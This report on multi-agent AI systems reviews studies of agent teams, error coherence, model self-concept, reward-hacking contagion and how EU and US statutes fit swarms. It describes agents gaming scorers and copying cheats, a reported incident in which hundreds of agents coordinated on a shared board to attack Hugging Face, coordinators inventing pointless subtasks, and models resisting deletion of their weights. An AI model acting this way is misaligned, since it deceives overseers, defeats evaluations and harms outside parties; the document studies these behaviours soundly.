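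They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their results without checking them. In the second, a coordinator directed the other agents. The third had no coordinator, and its agents debated until they agreed. The fourth had a coordinator but also let the other agents talk to each other. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

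| Task | One agent succeeds | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, but the effect varied widely by task. Financial analysis is easy to divide because agents can study the regulatory news, the company filings and the business at the same time. By contrast, crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps in a fixed order. The teams split this into separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and their messages used up tokens they needed for thinking.

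Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this only roughly, since teams gained a little on office tasks, where one agent already did well. If the pattern holds, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. But people will give better models harder tasks, on which one agent will again fail more often than not.

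Later studies mostly agree that a team of agents gains little over a single agent when both have the same budget. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on questions that require a model to connect several facts. At every budget above 100 tokens of thinking, the single agent was either the best or too close to the best to distinguish from it. The gaps were often small. With 500 tokens, for example, the single agent averaged 39.0% and a pair of debaters 38.0%.

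*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on simulated household tasks. Even with two to three times the computation, the team tied with the single agent, at 73.9%. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies, in which the single agent either had the same budget as the team or could try several times. On average, the teams scored about four points lower on a 100-point scale.

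### What more computation and less time are worth

Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets is the right way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but companies deciding what to build can spend more if the result is worth it. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a team in which Claude Opus 4 coordinated agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research tests. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the names, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

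The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. In a separate web-browsing test, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain therefore probably came from extra computation, although the finance results suggest that dividing this kind of work helps even without it.

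Suppose that one agent completes a research job 40% of the time for $1. A team costs $3.75, in line with the ratio of 15 to 4, and succeeds 76% of the time. The extra $2.75 per attempt raises the success rate by 36 percentage points, so the team is worth the money if a success is worth more than about $7.64. That is a small sum for a bank but a lot for a casual question. The client might do better by running the single agent three times. If its failures were independent and the client could recognise a good answer, the client would get one about 78% of the time, for $3. Repeated attempts would not help with a job like the list of board members if a single agent failed every time.

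Speed is often a better reason to use a team. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on controlling groups of robot arms, either as one agent or in one of three kinds of team. All four systems eventually completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but after six hours the single agent had completed 14 and the teams 22 or 23. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and a coordinator with helpers 5.5 hours. The teams used more tokens, because more agents had more to read.

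*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives stronger evidence for teams. It compares a team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone, with up to 12 hours for each agent. The team's advantage grew as the number of agents rose to ten. One likely reason for the contrast with *PACE* is that agents working for hours make discoveries they can share, while agents answering a quiz question have little to tell one another.

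Past a certain team size, however, starting another team worked better than adding members to the first. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit in software development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. Kim and colleagues measured how quickly communication grows with team size. One agent took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task, and they predict that a team of ten would take about 157.

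### How companies organise their agents

Companies nevertheless run swarms of hundreds of agents, mostly by keeping the agents from talking to each other. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a single coordinator with helpers that it creates as needed. This design suits current agents. As Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and replies, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived equals.

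The Chinese company Moonshot sells the best-documented example. Its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, could direct up to 100 helper agents, and K2.6 raised the limit to 300 in April. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the service now runs on Kimi K3 and finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Each helper keeps its own notes and reports only its main conclusions, so the coordinator doesn't have to read everything.

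Moonshot trained the coordinator to delegate and left the helpers unchanged. Coordinators in training tended either to hand the whole job to one helper or to invent pointless subtasks to appear to share the work. So the company rewarded real parallel work and completed subtasks as well as a good final result. It also measured each stage by its slowest helper. If three helpers took 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage counted as 20, so the coordinator gained nothing by adding helpers that did not shorten the longest part. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other company that had publicly described training a coordinator this way.

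Anthropic researchers used a large swarm of Claude agents to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours in 949 agent sessions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks during the search. The agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to the human researchers.

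The discovery Anthropic announced came from a side investigation. According to Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů*, a supervising agent sent another to check a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text and noticed an evenly spaced pattern of repeats. The researchers' instructions had not mentioned this pattern, so agents with rigidly divided tasks might have missed it.

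Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the agents as having only high-level direction from scientists. Constantin notes that people still set the task and reviewed the reports. When Anthropic announced the discovery, it did not know what the enzyme system does.

The search used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 per session. In 2025 Anthropic's research agents had context windows of about 200,000 tokens, so the whole search would have filled more than 1,000 of them. That is a good reason to divide the search, but it does not prove that a swarm finds more. One agent with the same number of tokens, careful notes and much more time might have found the same repeats.

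Smaller swarms now form inside ordinary products without the user asking for one. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, a reviewer for the newsletter One Useful Thing asked Claude Fable 5 for a map of travel times from various cities. The model started several other AIs to research the times, and they retrieved more than 2,200 flights. In 2025 Anthropic thought that most programming had too few parts that agents could work on at the same time, but its *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) links to the company's account of a C compiler built by a team of Claudes working in parallel.

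### Specialists or copies

The patchwork view expects general ability to come from specialists that are narrow on their own, but the large swarms of 2026 look different. All 949 sessions in the biology search used the same model, Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot's helpers take on different roles, such as investor or product manager, but only because their instructions differ, not because they have special abilities. Moonshot claims in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* that this design avoids groupthink. Separate notes do stop one helper's mistake from influencing the rest, but they don't prevent mistakes that all the helpers share because they run on the same model.

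When companies mix models, price seems to matter more than expertise. Fable's helpers in the map project appear to have been mostly Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model that is also general. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway and D'souza (2026) found that a strong coordinator with cheap planners got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-strong team for 13.9% of its extra cost. Cheap models made results worse when they wrote the code. A mixed team of 17 agents came within 1.4 points of a strong team of five at 70% lower cost. That saving is a good reason to mix models, but it has little to do with combining rare skills.

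Mixing models for ability has had weaker results. In a trial on web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger model in the mix. The trial covered only 13 combinations of general models, so it provides little evidence about teams that include, for example, a program built only to predict protein shapes.

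These examples also come from a biased sample. A company that develops a general model has a strong reason to fill its swarm with copies of that model, and it can give them all access to the same data. A patchwork might instead form between companies, where nobody runs a benchmark. Moonshot has taken a step towards more varied groups by releasing K2.6 with a research preview of swarms that combine different kinds of agents, according to the software company Verdent.

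### What developers are likely to build

Present evidence suggests that developers will use many agents when the work divides into parts, when it is too large for one agent to keep track of, or when a customer will pay to have it sooner. They will use one agent when each step depends on the last. A capable general model can work alone or as many copies, so the results favour copies of a general model over a collection of narrow ones, but they don't favour one agent over many.

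This forecast could prove wrong quite soon. The models that Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and an average run used only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so each member of a team of four had about 1,200. If models learn to use much longer texts reliably, one of the main reasons for dividing work will disappear. Training agents together, as OpenAI now sometimes does, could instead favour teams by making agents better at working together. Kim and colleagues also suggest that models might one day exchange their internal signals directly, which would avoid much of the overhead of putting everything into words.

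The experiments also measure success on one kind of task at a time. They can't show whether a group has the broad ability that AGI requires, or whether its members would keep to a common goal if they had the chance to do otherwise. Better performance doesn't settle where companies will put the boundary of a system, which may depend instead on contracts, privacy rules and access to data.

The number of agents may not be a fixed feature of a product, which is awkward for legislators. One of the systems in *RoboTeam* created helpers only when there was work to share. It used far fewer messages than the other teams and was still faster than a single agent. A rule that applied only to systems with more than ten agents, for example, could cover such a product for only part of a day, even if the model and the customer stayed the same.

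## How unified a single model is, and how unified a swarm is

A single model could pursue different goals in different conversations, and a thousand agents could act as if they had one plan. If coherence arguments are right, capable AIs will settle on consistent goals, and if the copies argument is also right, every instance of a model will share them. Researchers have begun to test both predictions on real models, and since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 they have also had a large swarm to study.

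### Consistent and random mistakes

Suppose an assistant moves the same set of accounts to new software 30 times, starting afresh each time, and misdirects a payment in every run. If the money always goes to the same wrong account, something is causing the assistant to choose that account, possibly an unintended goal. If the money goes to a different account each time, no goal explains the result.

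*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of AI models' error is systematic and how much is random. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme. They use a standard formula, error = bias² + variance, where *bias* is the gap between a model's average answer and the correct one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, or variance / (bias² + variance). It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

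They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more random its mistakes became. Hard questions take longer, which could have explained the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their mistakes were still more random. Raising the limit on how long a model may reason made mistakes slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because it gave the models room to catch their own mistakes.

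Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. As the models grew, their remaining mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

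Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This does not necessarily count against the unified view, because they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has an incoherence of 75%, yet its total error is a tenth as large and its answers vary less.

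The tasks in the main tests also had agreed right answers, which developers want their models to give. A hidden goal would produce bias only on questions where it changed the model's answer, and science exam questions are unlikely to be among them. Hägele and colleagues say that extracting hidden goals remains important, and they worry that consistent error would come to dominate where developers specify the training objective badly. They tested no models newer than 2025.

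In the same study, averaging several of o4-mini's attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. If the larger model in the example above averaged ten attempts, its variance would drop from 0.03 to 0.003 and its incoherence from 75% to about 23%. A group of copies that pool their answers can therefore behave more like a unified agent than any one copy does, but only if the copies can compare answers before any of them acts, because pooling would not reverse an action such as a payment that one copy had already sent.

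### One model in different settings

A model can make random mistakes and still have fixed goals, just as a chess player who blunders still wants to win. Goals that change with the setting would be a bigger problem for the copies argument. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing an AI's shutdown. They sometimes asked the question on its own and sometimes had the model choose while working on a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script.

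Models ranked outcomes in much the same order across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which models traded one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life could nearly double from one setting to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none of them when it was given only the bare question.

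These shifts were larger than those caused by rewording. In a related test about countries, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons for one model, while rephrasing the question did so in only 10%. But a model may express views it doesn't hold, as people do in school essays, and Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its guess about what the user expects. Their results are good evidence that a model's values can't be measured exactly, independent of the setting. They are weaker evidence that its instances would work against one another, since the instances would still agree that nuclear war is worse than a small debt.

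Sharing goals is also different from being one agent. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether that copy was them. Fewer than 1% of the responses were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. They trained one version to identify as its weights, another as its running instance, and others as their model family, goal or preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments.

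After this training, the versions that identified with their weights called an identical copy "me" in 70% of responses, and those that identified with their goal did so in 80%. Those that identified with the running instance never did. The weights versions also became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete their weights. But they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the original models. If an unrelated model would take over, they approved 18% of the time, compared with 58% for the original models.

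Hao and Ho used imaginary scenarios in which the model's choices had no consequences for it, so the size of these effects in real use is uncertain. Even so, the results suggest that identical weights don't determine whether copies treat themselves as one agent. A developer could use a small amount of extra training, without changing the tasks the copies perform, to push a million of them towards treating themselves as one agent or as a million agents, each with its own interest in staying switched on.

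### The organisation of the July swarm

Copies can cooperate closely without regarding one another as the same self. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents called one another "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

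In early July, OpenAI started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. OpenAI meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 began cooperating through a shared message board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They still tried to get a passing score, and sought information about the automated scorer that might help all of them do so.

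The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that took these assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half.

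The swarm seems to have been more loosely organised than press accounts suggest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "boss", and Gizmodo wrote of a "hive mind". But agents other than the coordinator issued about 90% of the assignments. Several of these agents, rather than the coordinator, led the attack on Hugging Face, including one that had made an important breakthrough in it. The coordinator joined the attack for a time and then apparently stopped pursuing it.

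The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, the owner of a shared file had gone silent, so an agent announced a countdown to give others time to object, then took over the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the agent. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages digitally, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures.

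The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed shared work despite its HOLD, and could not tell whether the change was careless or hostile.

Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments that could end their runs early but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large budget agreed to stop early after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it but backed out because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

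Wijk and colleagues describe serious limits to their evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, too much for anyone to read in that time, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying. They warn that its analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that it lied.

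The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI chose the dates they studied and could remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They did not examine the agents' training, but one researcher told them it had included collaborating with other agents in some cases, so the cooperation may have been less spontaneous than press reports suggested.

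### How cheating spreads

Many agents can end up doing the same thing without a common plan if each copies what it sees the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

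When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each submission. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a developer that tested only agents working alone would have had little warning of how often they cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

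Approval made the cheating spread faster, but agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not say whether the check had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated if it showed that the check had accepted it.

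Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

The habit largely disappeared outside the setting that produced it. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and when the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents did. The model's weights never changed, so the cheating depended on what was in each agent's context. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's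 goals are all in its weights.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often such an outbreak would start by itself in ordinary work.

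These agents had no leader and no joint project. Each was trying to get its own work accepted. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) argues that an effective group needs both a shared objective and members who contribute different things. Vaid's agents mostly repeated one another, whereas the agents on OpenAI's message board divided their work into what they called "lanes".

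### Was the swarm an agent?

The July swarm plausibly met List and Pettit's three conditions for a group agent: it had a picture of its surroundings, it had goals, and it could act on them. The agents kept a shared picture of the situation on their board and revised it. For example, when their machines kept restarting, they blamed a lack of memory, then dropped that theory as they found counterexamples. They also shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade their work, and much of what the group did over four days makes sense only given that mistake. The group's goal was to find a general way to get passing scores. It pursued that goal through projects that the investigators doubt any single agent of similar ability could have completed, even with a very long run. The work also continued when individual agents were replaced, as a company's work does when its staff change.

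The rival explanation is that hundreds of similar agents faced the same incentive. Most ran on one model, many had impossible tasks, and all had reason to read and add to a board full of useful information. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

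OpenAI's own account also fits this explanation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a single research model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, the company traced it to four patterns of behaviour. These include cheating for reward and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, both of which an agent can do alone.

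*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that calling themselves a swarm may have led the agents to act like one. A commenter suggested that the agents helped one another in the hope of getting help back, and the essay's author replied that both explanations could be true. Hao and Ho's results make the essay's proposal more plausible, because giving their models a new self-description was enough to change the models' choices, though Hao and Ho did this through training rather than messages.

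*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that ignores what a group's members say about themselves. A group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal predicts what it does. The paper's example is a common type of learning system in which an *actor* chooses whatever a *critic* rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward, but the system as a whole does. Any behaviour is rational for an agent that values every outcome equally, so a group counts as more than trivially an agent only if it changes what it does when its circumstances change.

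The July swarm did change after one agent found a promising way forward on 11 July. Hundreds of agents left other projects within hours, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. But a crowd of self-interested agents reading the same board would probably have done the same. A group agent would behave differently from such a crowd only when helping the group meant going against a member's own interests. The risky experiments are the best evidence for a group agent, but many of the volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost, so they were giving up little. An agent giving up a good chance of passing its own task to help the group would be much stronger evidence.

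Some of the projects look more like group agents than the swarm as a whole does. A team building one shared tool had a common picture of the work, a common aim and rules about who could act, if only for a few days. The 1,200 agents together were closer to a population with a common incentive, in which such teams kept forming. Genewein and colleagues expect that group agents may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of their members. The July records contain little sign of such a difference, since the group wanted what most of its members already wanted.

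The two explanations also call for different remedies. If a shared incentive was the cause, OpenAI could mostly fix the problem by removing the impossible tasks and retraining one model. If the group had become an agent, someone would also have to deal with the board, which held the group's knowledge and rules. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the board dropped. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing their messages as the first ones had.

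## What form of AI current laws assume

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one company's model, and they organised themselves on a message board. Current law has rules for the company and the model, but very few for the group the agents formed. The main AI statutes in the EU, California and New York all define "model" in some way, but none of them defines a group of agents.

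### Systems and models in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before capable agents were on sale. Article 3 defined 68 terms, but "agent" was not among them. The Act's duties apply mainly to AI systems and AI models.

An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. The definition doesn't limit how many models or agents a system may contain, so all 23 instances that moved the small firm's accounts could count as one system. A *general-purpose AI model* "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many products.

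The legal duties attached to an AI system depend on its use. A system is *high-risk* if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves one of a list of sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes sorting CVs and scoring people for credit among these purposes.

A provider's duties depend on what its model can do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries *systemic risk*, the provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as loss of control. Article 3 describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On the natural reading, a danger that appears only when several models below that level work together is not a systemic risk, however serious it is.

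Since abilities are hard to measure, regulators presume a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the same figure as the threshold for the stricter duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to them.

The Act assigns these duties to people and organisations by role. A *provider* develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for private use outside work. In the accounts example, companies A, B and C are providers of models, whoever sold the assistant is the provider of the system, and the small firm is the deployer. The roles can be assigned this way because somebody assembled the assistant and sold it as a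 product.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Frontier models in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

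Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates', was above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

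The reference to affiliates stops a company from staying under $500 million by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries. No similar clause adds up the computation used for several models.

A prosecutor might try to fill that gap with the statute's definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which is "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs. The EU defines an AI *system* in nearly the same words, the kind of confusion between models and systems that Sun and colleagues documented. The prosecutor could argue that a swarm is one engineered system and therefore one model. But the statute counts the computation used to train and later modify a single model, which doesn't suit a group of models that different people trained separately.

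New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's main definitions almost word for word but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. If 30 organisations trained one very large model together, as a smaller project did with INTELLECT-1, New York could perhaps treat them as a single developer. The clause would not cover a group that trained ten separate models if none of them was a frontier model, because a frontier developer must have trained at least one.

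Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 315 uses the same 10²⁶ figure and is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rules | What they apply to | Main test | Who has duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
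| EU, systemic risk | General-purpose model | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Provider | August 2025 |
| EU, high risk | AI system | Intended purpose | Provider and deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
| New York | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2027 |
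| Illinois | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer, with audits for large ones | January 2027 |

California's lawmakers knew that their definitions would age. They wrote into the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer. Lawmakers did not ask it to consider whether a single model is the right thing to measure.

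### Ten models below the threshold

Suppose that ten general-purpose models, each strongest in a different field, took 5 × 10²⁴ operations each to train, which is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. A coordinator built on one of them sends tasks to the others, and together they can do what only a much larger model could do alone. Training all ten took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU threshold, but no regulator would presume that any of them has high-impact capabilities, and none would count as a frontier model under the three states' laws.

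The remaining duties depend on who put the group together. If one company trained all ten models and sells them as a package, EU law treats it as the provider of ten models and one system. It must meet the ordinary duties for each model, and also the high-risk duties if the system serves a listed purpose. The systemic-risk duties would apply only if the Commission designated one of the models, which it would have to justify by that model's own capabilities. In California, the company would not have to publish a safety framework.

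If the company instead trains the ten networks together and releases them as one model, as DeepSeek did with its many experts, it has a single model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU threshold, although customers might notice no difference.

If ten companies each trained one model and a start-up connected them, each company would be responsible for its own model. The start-up would be a *downstream provider* under Article 3, meaning one that builds models into a system, and would have to assess the risks of the whole system only if it was high-risk. If the agents found one another on a public website, no one would be the provider of the group. Each business that sent an agent would be the deployer of that agent's system, and private users would have no role under the Act.

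Adding up the computation used to train each model can overstate the total when the models share a base model. If all ten started from the same base model, which took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and each then received another 10²⁴, California would count 5 × 10²⁴ for each, which adds up to 5 × 10²⁵. The developers would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, because they trained the base model once. Training computation can also understate what a swarm of copies can do, because ten thousand copies of a model need no more training than one. A threshold based on training therefore cannot reflect anything the copies gain by working together.

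For now, this gap is smaller than the arithmetic suggests. The big swarms of 2026 ran mostly on the leading developers' own models, which the thresholds were written to cover, and combining different models has so far added little ability. But training is becoming more efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues assume, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would match one that took 4.5 × 10²⁵ two years earlier. Models below the EU threshold would then be as capable as models that had recently been well above it, and therefore more useful in a group.

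California's law still applies to some extent when a group of smaller models includes a frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer whose frontier model directed nine small ones in an attack would struggle to use that exception.

### Treating linked systems as one

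Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, regulators would treat several AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system. The draft, as quoted by the AI compliance software company Enzai, would do the same for "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided that together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

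A company that sells recruitment software might divide the work among four agents. One collects applications, another copies qualifications into a table, a third compares them with the job description, and a fourth recommends whom to interview. The AI Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision, so the company could claim that its first two agents are exempt. Under the draft, they would not be exempt if the overall system influenced key aspects of the hiring decision. The law firm Slaughter and May says the aim is to prevent companies from avoiding the rules through "strategic system design".

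Joint purpose is a sensible way to draw a boundary around a swarm, because regulators could apply it without counting agents or deciding whether the group has a mind of its own. It works less well when nobody gave the agents a joint purpose. Article 3 defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and agents with unrelated owners that meet online have no such documents in common.

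If thousands of household assistants each buy electricity when it is cheapest, a price drop one night could lead them all to start charging cars in the same minute and cause the local grid to fail. None of the assistants is a safety component of the grid, and none of their providers intended them to operate in combination. The draft would not treat them as a single system, and classifying each assistant separately would not account for the simultaneous charging that caused the failure.

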